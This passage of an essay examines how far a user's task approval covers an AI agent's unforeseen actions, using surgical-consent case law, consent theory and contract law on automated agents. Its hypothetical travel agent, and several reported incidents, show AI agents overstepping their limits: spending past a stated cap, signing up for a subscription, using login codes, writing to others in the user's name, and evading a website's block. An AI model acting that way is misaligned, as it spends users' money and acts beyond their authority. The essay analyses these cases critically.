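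Brown accepted that a surgeon who discovers an unexpected condition during an operation may extend it if the condition endangers the patient's life or health. But this surgeon had examined the left ear separately, after finding the agreed operation on the right ear unnecessary, and the evidence did not establish that the left ear needed immediate treatment. The surgeon also pointed out that the patient's family physician was in the room, looked at the left ear and raised no objection. Brown replied that the patient had asked the physician to come because she was nervous, and nothing showed that he could agree to a different operation for her. Similarly, a supervising program that lets an AI agent's step go ahead cannot agree to that step for the user unless the user gave it that power.

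When *Mohr v. Williams* came back to the court, Lewis (1906) explained that the evidence had not conclusively shown consent, express or implied, so a jury had to decide whether the patient had consented. The first jury had awarded $14,322.50, which the trial judge considered excessive, and the Minnesota Supreme Court let his order for a new trial stand. Brown added that any damages should reflect the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith. Someone who takes a useful, well-meant step without permission can therefore owe less for it, but the step is still unauthorized.

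In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a Nova Scotia surgeon repairing a hernia found that the patient's left testicle was severely damaged. According to the summary in *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, he had to remove it to treat the hernia. The patient sued because he had never agreed to the removal, but he lost. The surgeon had encountered conditions neither of them had anticipated, and had acted to protect the patient's health and possibly his life.

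Chief Justice Chisholm could have reached this result by holding that the patient had implicitly agreed, but he thought that would be a fiction. Siebrasse (1989), in *Malette v. Shulman*, quotes his preference "to put consent altogether out of the case" in a great emergency that nobody could anticipate, and to rely on the surgeon's duty to save life or preserve health. On this reasoning, the patient's consent covered only the hernia, and the surgeon's duty allowed him to go further.

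*Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), from British Columbia, reached the opposite result. During a caesarean section, the surgeon found fibroids (growths in the womb) and sterilized the patient because the growths might become dangerous later. According to Case Judgments' *Murray v McMurchy*, the court reasoned that the fibroids posed no immediate danger, so the choice belonged to the patient even if sterilization was medically advisable. Her husband had signed a general consent form, but it didn't authorize sterilization. The court awarded her $3,000.

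The Supreme Court of Canada later cited both cases in a passage of *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980) that Gower (2008) reproduces in *M.S.Z. v. Dr. M*. The court confined claims of medical battery, meaning unlawful touching, to non-emergency treatment given without any consent or beyond the consent given. In one of its other examples, a patient told a doctor to repair his hand and not to amputate it, but the doctor amputated it. In another, a patient agreed to a toe operation and got a spinal fusion.

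The decision most favorable to surgeons came from North Carolina, in *Phoebe G. Kennedy v. Dr. Fountain Parrott* (1956). Kennedy agreed to have her appendix out. Parrott, her surgeon, noticed enlarged cysts on her left ovary and punctured them. She developed phlebitis (vein inflammation) in her leg. Chief Justice Barnhill rejected both her negligence claim and her argument that the puncture was an unauthorized operation.

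Barnhill thought the old rule belonged to a time when surgeons operated in people's homes on conscious patients who could answer questions. Patients were now anesthetized, and surgeons could not finish diagnosing an internal illness until they had made the incision. Because patient and surgeon both know this, he read consent to a major internal operation as general unless there is proof to the contrary. The surgeon may treat "any abnormal or diseased condition in the area of the original incision" if sound judgment requires it, the patient can't consent, and nobody with authority to consent for the patient is immediately available. Otherwise, Barnhill wrote, Dr. Parrott would have had to take off his gown and look for a relative, or close the incision and tell Kennedy about the cysts after she woke.

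This rule is broader than the case required. Kennedy called no expert witnesses, five experts for the surgeon testified that the puncture had not caused the phlebitis, and the puncture itself was simple. Barnhill also relied on *Bennan v. Parsonnet* (1912), a New Jersey case about a surgeon who found a second, more serious rupture and operated on that one. The court reasoned that the patient, by choosing the surgeon, had chosen someone to represent him while he was unconscious. On that reasoning, the surgeon is an agent with implied authority, so *Kennedy* partly applies view one.

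### What the courts weighed

| Case | How urgent? | Same purpose? | Same site? | What did the patient lose for good? | Could it wait? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mohr* (1905) | Not shown to be immediate | No, she had complained only of the right ear | No | Part of the eardrum | Probably | Jury could find battery |
| *Marshall* (1933) | Danger to health, possibly to life | Yes | Yes | A testicle | The court treated it as an emergency | Surgeon won |
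| *Murray* (1949) | Future risk only | No | Yes | The ability to have children | Yes | Patient won |
| *Kennedy* (1956) | Potential danger | No | Near the incision | Little, on the court's view | Yes, but perhaps with a second operation | Surgeon won |

No single column explains the results. The surgeon in *Murray* lost even though he was already operating in the right place, while the surgeon in *Marshall* won even though he removed an organ. A shared purpose isn't always enough to protect the surgeon either. In *Franklyn v. Peabody* (1930), a Michigan surgeon took a little tissue from a patient's thigh to repair her stiff finger. The court held that operating on the thigh without her consent was a trespass if her account was true.

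*Kennedy* and *Murray* are hard to reconcile. Fibroids are an abnormal condition in the area of a caesarean incision, so under Barnhill's rule a surgeon who found them could sterilize the patient if his colleagues testified that this was good practice. *Liability of a Surgeon for the Extension of an Authorized Operation*, an unsigned 1956 note in the *Duke Bar Journal*, raises this problem with the North Carolina decision. The commentator thought that a test based on the incision would allow some procedures it shouldn't and forbid others that the patient's complaint required. A test based on accepted surgical practice would let the medical profession decide how far its own permission extends. Surgeons tend to favor anything that is medically good for the patient, even removing a wart during an appendectomy.

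The commentator preferred to ask what was necessary to relieve the complaint that brought the patient in, but thought a surgeon treating a minor complaint still shouldn't greatly increase the risk or take away the use of part of the body. The commentator recommended weighing the risk and inconvenience of waiting against the risk and disabling effect of going ahead. That seems to me the best summary of the four cases, although it gives a surgeon little guidance in advance.

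Patients can also set limits in advance, and those are much harder to override. Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital in 1979 after a car crash, with a card in her purse refusing blood "under any circumstances" because she was a Jehovah's Witness. Dr. Shulman gave her transfusions that may well have saved her life. The trial judge awarded her $20,000, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). In an emergency, a doctor may treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that a reasonable person would want help, but not against instructions the patient has left. Siebrasse, writing about the trial judgment, objected that a doctor with minutes to act could reasonably doubt whether an undated card reflected her current wishes. The disagreement is mainly about how much doubt excuses ignoring a limit.

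For AI agents, the most important column in the table is probably the one showing whether the step could wait. Barnhill relaxed the old rule because the patient could no longer answer, and he quoted a Latin maxim that when the reason for a law changes, the law changes too. Most people who use an agent are awake and can be reached by phone. By Barnhill's reasoning, they should get the older rule, under which the surgeon had to ask because the patient could answer.

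### What fixes the scope of a consent

Courts usually have to decide only whether one act went too far, but philosophers have asked more generally which facts determine what a consent permits. Tom Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) is a book on this question. The main candidates are what the person giving consent intended, what they communicated, and what the available evidence supports.

Larry Alexander, Heidi Hurd and Peter Westen defend a version of the intention account in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016), a reply to an article by Dougherty. They treat consent as a state of mind. Whether someone expressed it affects how far we can blame another person for acting on a mistake, but not whether there was consent. This fits the idea that consent protects a person's control over their own life. If I didn't mean to let you do something, it seems odd that I could have permitted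 it by choosing my words badly.

Renée Jorgensen Bolinger puts more weight on communication. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (2019), she argues that people need to be able to tell when they have permission, because otherwise many valuable interactions would be too morally risky. She concludes that communicating consent is enough to give it, but that the same argument limits which behavior others may treat as communicating consent.

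Dougherty defends an evidence account in the book. People use consent to justify themselves to each other, as in "you said I could", and a private intention can't serve that purpose because the other person can't see it. He concludes that consent is behavior that expresses a person's will about how someone else may act, and that its scope depends on the evidence about how to interpret that behavior.

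Suppose a user writes "tidy my inbox", picturing newsletters going into folders, and the agent deletes three thousand old messages. On the intention account, the user permitted filing but not deletion, however reasonable the agent's reading was. But the account has trouble with steps the user never pictured. If an intention covers only what someone has in mind, creating a folder called "Travel" is out of scope too. If it covers anything that serves a general aim, such as making the mailbox manageable, deletion might be in scope after all. The user may not have had an intention specific enough to settle which steps were permitted.

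On the communication account, approval covers what the user got across. A user who says "tidy" conveys to almost anyone that messages may be moved, but not that they may be deleted. The account runs into difficulty when an instruction gets lost, as Summer Yue's instruction to wait did. If a limit counts only while the recipient grasps it, a forgetful agent has more permission than an attentive one. A defender can reply that Yue had communicated the limit when the agent received it, and that losing it later changed nothing. That reply is harder to use when a lead agent never passes a condition on to the agent that does the work.

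On the evidence account, the agent should consider everything that helps interpret the request. Ten years of archived mail and an almost empty trash folder suggest this user doesn't want messages deleted. A habit of clearing out everything older than a month suggests the opposite. Either way, the one-line request is strong evidence for filing and weak evidence for deletion. The account can allow results the user hates. If someone who deletes old mail every month needs it this month for a lawsuit and hasn't told anyone, deleting it could fall within their consent.

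An agent with access to a whole mailbox can find clues that no human assistant would have, and the user can't predict what it will infer from them. If consent expanded with the agent's ability to draw inferences, the most intrusive agent would have the widest permission. One fix would be to let only evidence the user could expect the agent to rely on expand its permission, but let any evidence narrow it.

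With that restriction, the evidence account seems the most useful for an agent deciding what to do, because the agent has only evidence to act on. Even someone who believes that intention determines consent would have to tell the agent to act on the best evidence of the user's intention. The accounts differ more afterward, when the agent has read the evidence properly and the user is still unhappy. The intention account then implies that the agent exceeded the consent without being at fault, while the evidence account implies that it stayed within the consent. All of the accounts leave open the separate question of whether consent is valid when it is given before anyone knows what steps the agent will take.

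### Does a narrow scope make delegation pointless?

The main objection to view two is also the practical argument for view one. If every step the user didn't foresee is out of scope, the user must either plan the whole trip in advance or stay available to approve each new step, and the agent saves them little more than typing. The court in *Bennan* made the same point about surgery, rejecting the idea that a surgeon could work to a patient's "plans and specifications". Barnhill noted that patients usually choose a physician they trust to treat the problem, rather than specifying what the physician should do.

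I think a person can consent to a kind of act as well as to a single act. A patient can tell the surgeon to do whatever turns out to be necessary. The *Duke Bar Journal* note mentions an Oregon surgeon who took out a patient's tonsils during a nasal operation. The court held him liable and observed that the patient had given no such general direction. A traveler can likewise write "trains or planes, any airline, up to €900", which gives the agent consent for thousands of different bookings.

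Some acts need more explicit approval than others. The Duke commentator argued that patients who don't want their surgeon to use discretion should have to say so. If patients had to ask for discretion instead, few would think to do it, and most would lose the benefits of good surgery. The exception is an extra step that carries a real risk or takes away the use of part of the body. For an AI agent, this suggests a wide scope for searching, comparing fares and choosing a seat, where a user with strong preferences can state them, and a narrow scope for things like deleting records, writing to people in the user's name or committing the user to future payments.

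This reply works only if someone other than the agent's maker decides which acts are routine. A company that defines an "ordinary step" by what its own product usually does has the same conflict of interest that the Duke commentator saw in the medical profession. Letting users choose the categories helps if they understand what each one contains. Matt Robb chose "Always" for Meta's Muse without realizing that this included giving a buyer his address.

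A company also can't call a step unforeseen if its product runs into the same situation every week. PastPaperHero's *Bang v. Charles T. Miller Hosp* summarizes a Minnesota case whose rule was that a physician who can reasonably anticipate the alternatives should explain them and let the patient decide first, unless there is an immediate emergency. A travel agent that often finds fares tied to a membership could ask about memberships before it starts.

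This reply brings the narrow view close to view one for routine acts, since both let the agent choose the carrier and the seat. They still disagree about everything else. Under view one, the agent can justify an unmentioned step by arguing that it was a reasonable means to the user's goal, but under view two it has to point to something the user agreed to.

### The Lisbon trip under the narrow view

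Under both views, the approval covers the €640 booking (step 1). The user agreed to the buying of tickets, and someone who sets a €900 limit has accepted that up to €900 might be lost if the trip falls through. Both views also exclude the held seat (step 6), and they do so for the same reason.

Approval also doesn't cover moving the talk (step 4) on either view. On the narrow view, the only reason needed is that writing to an organizer in someone's name is a different kind of act from buying a ticket.

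The membership at €35 a month (step 5) shows the difference more clearly. View one left some room for an agent that joined and cancelled the same day, but the narrow view leaves none, because the user agreed to buy a fare and not to join anything. The user might even be pleased, but that would not change what they agreed to. In *Mohr*, the ear surgeon's claim that he had left his patient better off bore only on damages.

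The two views probably disagree about the login code (step 2). View one allowed the agent to use it if the fare required an account. Under the narrow view, permission to search a mailbox for travel details doesn't cover using messages that prove who the user is, just as permission to enter land for one purpose doesn't cover entering it for another. Under the evidence account, the answer could change if the setup screen had clearly explained that the agent would read codes to open travel accounts. Without that explanation, the agent should ask the user to read out the code, which takes a few seconds.

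The most expensive disagreement is over the €980 rebooking (step 3), which added €340 to the bill when only €260 remained under the limit. In *Mulloy v. Hop Sang*, the case of the amputated hand, the patient's express instruction settled the question of consent, and the user's limit should do the same. Although § 892A denies consent only for the excess, that doesn't help the agent, because nobody can buy the first €260 of a €340 fare. If the new tickets had cost €250, the agent would have had consent, since a second booking under the limit is substantially the same conduct as the first.

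View one allowed the €980 booking if the user was unreachable and the loss serious enough. The narrow view can allow this too, but only as Chisholm does, by treating the emergency as an excuse for acting without consent. That excuse might hold here, because "under €900" is less emphatic than Malette's card, and the user didn't add "whatever happens". But the agent would have to tell the user that it had spent money without permission and explain why, and it couldn't claim that the original request had covered the extra €80.

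## View three: using the agent makes its acts the user's

On a third view, whoever uses an automated system is responsible for what it does to the people it deals with. An airline that sells a seat to the Lisbon user's agent receives a name, a card number and an order, but never sees what the user typed. Both earlier views start from the user's words, so neither helps the airline work out whether it has sold a ticket. On the third view, the airline doesn't need to know what the user approved, because the scope of the approval matters only between the user and the company behind the agent.

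Online shops already follow this rule. A retailer can't deny a sale merely because its website accepted the order without an employee looking at it. View three applies the same rule to buyers who use agents.

The user picked the agent, connected the card and stands to gain from the purchase, while the airline has no way to check the user's private instructions. If those instructions could undo a sale, a dishonest user could let an agent buy a ticket, wait to see whether fares fell, and then falsely claim the agent had broken a limit. Sellers would have to raise prices for everyone to cover that risk or refuse to deal with agents.

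### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

The fullest statement of this view is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it. It covers computer systems that can act without a person needing to review or intervene, including non-deterministic ones, which, like language models, can give different outputs for the same input.

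Under Article 7, if the two sides of a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, such as the rules of a marketplace they both joined, that procedure applies. Otherwise, Article 7(2) attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Under Article 7(3), surprise alone is no reason to deny attribution, so the Lisbon user can't disown the €980 trip just by showing that they never expected it.

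It isn't always obvious who "uses" an agent. In its guide to the text, UNCITRAL (2025) tells courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action. The factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action itself, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties. That person need not have known about the individual operations, and a court need not determine what they had in mind.

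In the Lisbon case, the company behind the agent built the software and determines much of how it behaves. The user chose the errand, connected the card and gets the trip. Control is the weakest reason to attribute the purchase to the user, because someone who types one sentence controls far less than a firm that configures its own purchasing software. But it would be strange to attribute the purchase to the software company, because that would mean the airline sold a seat to a company that had no use for one.

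According to UNCITRAL's guide, attribution under the Model Law only identifies the person behind an output. Article 7(4) leaves the legal consequences to other law, including the rules that let someone out of a contract because of a mistake. The Model Law also leaves agency law in place, and it doesn't affect any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system.

It applies only to forming and performing contracts, so it covers the tickets and the membership but probably not the email to the conference organizer, unless the user had a speaking contract. OpenAI couldn't have used it to determine who answers for the stranger's crypto account either. Article 10 does address wrongdoing in a contract setting, providing that nobody escapes the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because an automated system did it.

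### When the other side may not rely on the result

Article 8 softens the rule. It is optional and appears in square brackets in the official text. Some drafters thought countries' existing contract law could handle unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with it, while others thought such a rule could fill gaps.

Under Article 8, the other side may not rely on an action if the person using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that this person didn't expect it. Suppose an agent told to restock a home printer orders 400 ink cartridges. No household would expect that, and a shop that sees a residential address and an order history of two cartridges a year should realize something has gone wrong. If the agent instead buys two cartridges for the wrong model, the user may be just as surprised, but the shop has no reason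 to suspect anything, so the user has to pay.

Under UNCITRAL's guide, the first condition depends on what someone in the user's position could reasonably have expected when the agent acted, not on what the user actually expected. Courts are to consider the type of transaction, the purpose of the contract and the usual practice. They can also consider information the user received about how the system works, although, according to the guide, the user might not have understood it. One suggestion during drafting was to treat an action as unexpected if the person would have refused the contract, or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms, had they known about the action from the start.

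The protection covers unexpected results from a system that works as designed, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders. But it applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties", so a seller could use its standard terms to make buyers responsible for every output of their agents, expected or not, and the agent might accept those terms on the user's behalf. Consumers would then depend on whatever protection their country gives them against unfair contract terms.

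The second condition is hard to apply when the seller is also a computer program, because a program doesn't know anything. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut its price-quoting program off from outside market data, which left few orders on the exchange. The exchange's software then closed the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money. B2C2's program sold them ether at about ten bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set that as a fallback price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

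Quoine argued that the trades were void because nobody would knowingly pay such a price. Under the common law, a contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. The majority asked whether the person who wrote B2C2's program had known, at any time from writing it until the trades happened, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. He had not, so Quoine was liable for breach of contract. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the trades. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and he thought the answer was that something had obviously gone wrong.

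Both programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, so the programmer had settled the price in advance, and it made sense to look at his state of mind. An AI agent's developer has no view about any particular purchase, because the model works it out later. Article 8 seems better suited to such agents because it lets a court find that the seller *should* have known, which is closer to Mance's test than to the majority's. If an airline's fare software sold an AI agent a seat for €34,000, the majority's approach would protect the airline unless its programmers had counted on mistaken buyers. Under Article 8, the absurd price would itself be evidence that the airline should have known.

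### European rules and a draft for businesses

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model rules and principles, has proposed several answers. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) attributed an automated decision to the system's operator. "Operator" is hard to apply to AI agents, because a user assigns the task while a company runs the agent. UNCITRAL shifted its focus from operators to the contracting parties because the operator may be an outside company.

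The Institute's later rules cover contracts that consumers make through digital assistants. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), its members adopted the 25 articles on April 15, 2025. Like the Model Law, they are a proposal for legislators. Unlike the Model Law, they also cover how companies must design an assistant, what the contract between consumer and supplier must contain, and when the supplier is liable to third parties. If an assistant goes wrong, it is easier to accept that the consumer is bound to the airline when the supplier has legal duties of its own.

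The Institute is also working with UNCITRAL on contract terms that businesses could use before any legislation arrives. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is still a working draft, dated May 28, 2026, which the Institute has neither approved nor adopted. The two law professors note that a consumer version would have to change because of the law on unfair terms.

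Under the draft, the party using a system bears the effects of its actions, but the parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome". The draft distinguishes this from a merely unwanted outcome and offers three definitions. The first covers actions outside the parameters or purposes set in the parties' contract, the second covers actions the parties could not reasonably have expected, and the third covers actions that deviate from the parameters or objectives the user set for the system. The Lisbon purchases show how much these tests differ, although the draft isn't meant for a traveler booking a conference trip.

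| Test for an unexpected outcome | The rebooking during the strike | The €35-a-month membership |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the contract's parameters | No, if the contract lets software book and change tickets | Yes, if the contract covers only tickets |
| Outside reasonable expectation | Probably not, because travelers often rebook during strikes | Arguable, and more so if few fares require a membership |
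| Outside the user's own settings | Yes, because it breaks the €900 limit | Yes, because the €900 is already spent |

The test based on the user's settings protects the user best, but the seller can't see those settings, so it brings back the risk that a user will disown a bad purchase by pointing to a private limit. The draft reduces that risk by requiring each side to set up its system in line with the contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also let the parties choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. Under one option, the outcome doesn't bind the user. Under another, the user must object promptly, and both sides then review the action and decide together whether to drop it. A third lets the user reject or accept the outcome, with prompt notice either way. The strictest option binds a user who fails to object promptly.

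These notice rules would be hard on people who let agents work overnight without checking the results. A company can assign someone to read the agent's log every morning, but Sebastian Heyneman found out about his Davos sponsorship only after the agent had finished negotiating it.

### American law

In the United States, the main text on automated contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has enacted. Section 14 allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. It also covers contracts between a person and someone else's program. Ordinary law determines the content of these contracts. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments say a person's acts include those of their electronic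 agent, which the comments describe as a tool.

The drafters wrote with simpler programs in mind, but in their comments they anticipated software that might learn from experience and devise its own instructions. They expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. So improvising alone probably doesn't take an AI agent outside the Act.

UETA has nothing quite like Article 8. Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes made when dealing with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to correct them. That helps a shopper who types 11 instead of 1, but it probably doesn't help a shopper whose own agent orders 11 instead of 1.

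For human agents, American law protects outsiders through apparent authority. Under § 2.03 of the Third Restatement, the outsider must have reasonably believed that the agent had authority, and that belief must come from something the principal said or did. Suppose a restaurant owner introduces a supplier to "my buyer" and privately tells the buyer to spend no more than $10,000. If the buyer orders $12,000 of equipment, the supplier can enforce the order unless it knew about the cap, even though the buyer had no actual authority for it.

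The doctrine fits AI agents only loosely. A website often can't tell that software is placing the order, so the seller believes the customer is at the keyboard and forms no view about anyone's authority. If the agent does identify itself, the user's choice to log it in and connect a card could count as the conduct that makes it look authorized. Either way, the attribution rules also make the order the user's, and they do so in fewer steps.

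Regulation E, the federal rules that cover payments from a bank account, generally treats a transfer as authorized if the consumer gave the credentials to the person who made it. Under 12 CFR 1005.2(m), this rule applies until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary applies it to a family member who spends more than the consumer allowed, so the consumer is fully liable. Even where this rule doesn't apply, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone else initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

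Software might not count as a "person" under this rule, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization. But that may not help the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer initiated the transfer, so it can't be unauthorized. If the company behind the agent initiated it, the consumer probably gave that company access, in which case the exclusion applies. The consumer may have the best argument when nobody handed over the credentials, such as when an agent finds a bank card number in an old email and uses it.

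### Whose permission counts on someone else's website

A user can approve an agent's visit to a website whose owner has refused it, as happened in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the store. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the federal anti-hacking law (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) and a similar California statute.

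On March 9, 2026, the district court sided with Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, whether or not the users had. The Ninth Circuit had already held, in a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that used Facebook members' logins, that a platform may revoke an outsider's access even if users shared their credentials voluntarily, according to Mondaq.

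On August 4, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction, holding that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. It did not hold that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), a lawyer's account of the ruling, quotes the court calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In the court's view, the user was the one visiting the store. As National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains, this depended on how Comet works. The user's browser communicates with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions.

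The judges ruled only on what "access" means under the anti-hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. A footnote, which Eric Goldman quotes in his comments on McCarthy's post, preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman asks where this leaves the users, who might now face claims themselves. Amazon has already used its terms against Meta's Muse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that a popup tells shoppers an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

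On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint. In December, a federal judge dismissed some of the new claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The August ruling depended on how the browser communicates with Amazon, so a version that works differently could lead to a different ruling.

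### Paying for a step and agreeing to it

Attribution settles who has to pay, but people can owe money for acts they never agreed to. A restaurant owner who has to honor the $12,000 order still hasn't approved spending more than $10,000. They pay the supplier and then take the matter up with the buyer. View three fails as an account of which steps a task approval covers, because it would attribute the €980 booking to the user whether the request had set a limit of €900, €500 or no limit.

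A defender can accept this. The Model Law separates attribution from liability. A rule for sellers has to establish whom they can hold to a deal, preferably without a dispute over someone's chat history, and it can do that without explaining what the user wanted. The earlier views still matter when the user asks the company behind the agent for a refund.

Accepting the risk that an agent will improvise is different from permitting what it does. A bolder defender of this view would overlook that difference by saying that users in a way agree to whatever an agent does, since everyone knows agents improvise. Someone who lends a friend a car accepts that the friend might crash it, and may have to deal with the insurer, but hasn't given the friend permission to drive it to another country. Similarly, a company that sold an agent shouldn't be able to cite the attribution rule as proof that its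 customer approved a purchase. The rule is meant to protect outsiders, and the company is best placed to prevent the mistake, for example by having the payment system refuse anything above the user's limit.

The case for view three is stronger between businesses than for consumers. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a party bears the risk of a system it uses in its "trade-related activities". A company that places thousands of automated orders can absorb an occasional bad one, negotiate terms with its suppliers and pay someone to configure the software. A consumer who books one trip can do little of this. If consumers must answer to sellers for what their agents do, they need a practical way to recover the loss from the agent's supplier, which the Model Law leaves to other law.

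### The rebooking and the membership

The rebooking (step 3) took the trip to €980, but the carriers saw only a new order for €340, an ordinary price for last-minute travel. Under Article 7, the order is the user's. Article 8 probably doesn't help the user, even if the explicit limit means the user could not reasonably have expected the purchase, because the carriers had no reason to know about the limit. The answer might change if the agent had told an airline's sales chat that its user had only €260 left, or had presented a signed payment mandate that showed the limit.

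American law would give the same result. The user's electronic agent formed a contract under UETA, and if the money came from an American bank account, Regulation E would not protect a user who had connected the card and received the tickets. The user therefore pays the carriers and has to seek any refund from the company behind the agent. Whether the company owes the extra €80, as a human agent would, depends on its contract with the user and on consumer law.

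The user has a stronger argument about the membership (step 5). Someone who asks for a trip to Lisbon could reasonably expect tickets, seat fees and perhaps a baggage charge, but not a monthly payment that continues after they get home. So the first condition of Article 8 may well hold. The second depends on the seller. If the seller adds the membership to the cheapest fare by default and knows that software is buying, it could be expected to realize that many of the software's users did not want to join.

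The seller can know this only if it can tell that an agent is buying. Perplexity chose not to send the signal that would have shown Amazon when its Assistant was active, and Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself. An agent that doesn't identify itself may get past a website's block, but its user can lose the protection of Article 8, because the seller can say it thought a human had read the offer.

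Ordinary consumer law may be more useful. In the European Union, consumers who sign up for a service online generally have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, but this right does not cover airline and rail tickets. In the United States, federal law requires sellers to get a consumer's express informed consent before charging for an online subscription. Regulation E requires the consumer's signed or similarly authenticated authorization for recurring transfers from a bank account. It is unclear whether an agent's click satisfies either requirement.

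The European period is longer if the seller never told the consumer about the right to withdraw, so it matters whether telling the agent counts as telling the consumer. If it does, and the agent's final message doesn't mention the membership, the user could first learn of it from a bank statement after the 14 days have passed.

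## View four: some steps need a fresh approval

On the fourth view, the first approval lasts only up to certain points, which the user and the company behind the agent set in advance. When the agent reaches one, it must stop and get a new approval, even if the next step is reasonable and the user would probably agree. A condition that makes the agent stop is called a re-consent trigger. In the Lisbon case, asking before joining would have spared the user the membership and the argument over who pays for it.

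A homeowner who tells a builder "call me before you spend more than $500 extra" doesn't have to foresee a rotten joist under the bathroom floor, and the builder doesn't have to guess how much the homeowner cares about fixing it. View one relies on the agent's reading of what the user wants, and view two on what the user agreed to at the start. On view four, the agent only has to recognize a boundary when it reaches one. It can improvise freely until then, so delegating the errand is still worthwhile.

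Much depends on which steps need fresh approval. If too few do, the agent can do something the user hates without asking, but requiring approval for too many would leave the user answering questions all day.

### What should make an agent stop

The most familiar triggers depend on the effect of a step: whether anyone can undo it, what it costs, whether it binds the user, and whether it affects other people. In the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the models to minimize irreversible side effects and favor approaches that disrupt the user and others least. In one example, a user asks for help unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. The model is supposed to offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user explicitly asked for deletion, so the request would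 cover it under either of the first two views. OpenAI still wants the model to ask, because it might pick the wrong emails.

The American rule on consent to online subscriptions already works this way for one kind of binding step.

An agent can also depart from its mandate, a recorded approval that states its own limits. It might use a tool, password or seller that the mandate doesn't include, or use a permitted tool for another purpose. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, imagines an employee called Emily who asks her company's AI agent to get her viewing access to a dashboard about one client. She confirms a single request for that access. The agent would need a fresh confirmation to request a different dashboard or more than viewing access.

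Sometimes the step is exactly what the user approved, but the circumstances have changed. Emily might stop working with the client before the person in charge of the dashboard signs off on her request. In Vuppala's design, the request then pauses for review, even though nobody has withdrawn anything. Under § 3.09 of the Restatement, an agent has to work out on its own that its authority has ended. A trigger is easier to follow because the agent only has to ask.

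Clinical trials offer an older precedent, since people join a trial before anyone knows how the treatment will turn out. Under 21 CFR 50.25, a rule of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, the consent form must, where appropriate, state that researchers will tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. Participants can then decide whether to leave. Similarly, an agent that learns of a strike could have to report it even if it can still finish the errand under the limit. The comparison is weaker on who decides what counts as significant, because researchers answer to an ethics board that can disagree with them, while an agent usually makes that judgment alone.

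Elapsed time can also trigger a fresh approval. OpenAI requires every agreed scope to include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. The deadline lets people update the scope if their plans have changed in ways the agent couldn't notice, though it can also pass when nothing has changed.

Ordinary software can enforce some of these triggers by checking a date, a running total or a seller's name against a record. It can't easily determine whether a step serves a new purpose, so the model taking the step usually has to judge that, and models may not be good at recognizing the limits of their authority. A trigger also doesn't work if the user turns it off by mistake, as Matt Robb seems to have done when he chose "Always" for Meta's Muse.

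### Writing the limits down

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI accepts that an agent will have to fill in details the user left out, provided it carefully controls the real-world side effects. The Model Spec handles this mainly through an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets out the smaller goals the agent may pursue, the acceptable side effects (such as money spent or data used), and when the agent must pause. A product's design can set the scope, for example through a coding tool's setting for applying changes automatically. Otherwise, the model can agree on it with the user at the start.

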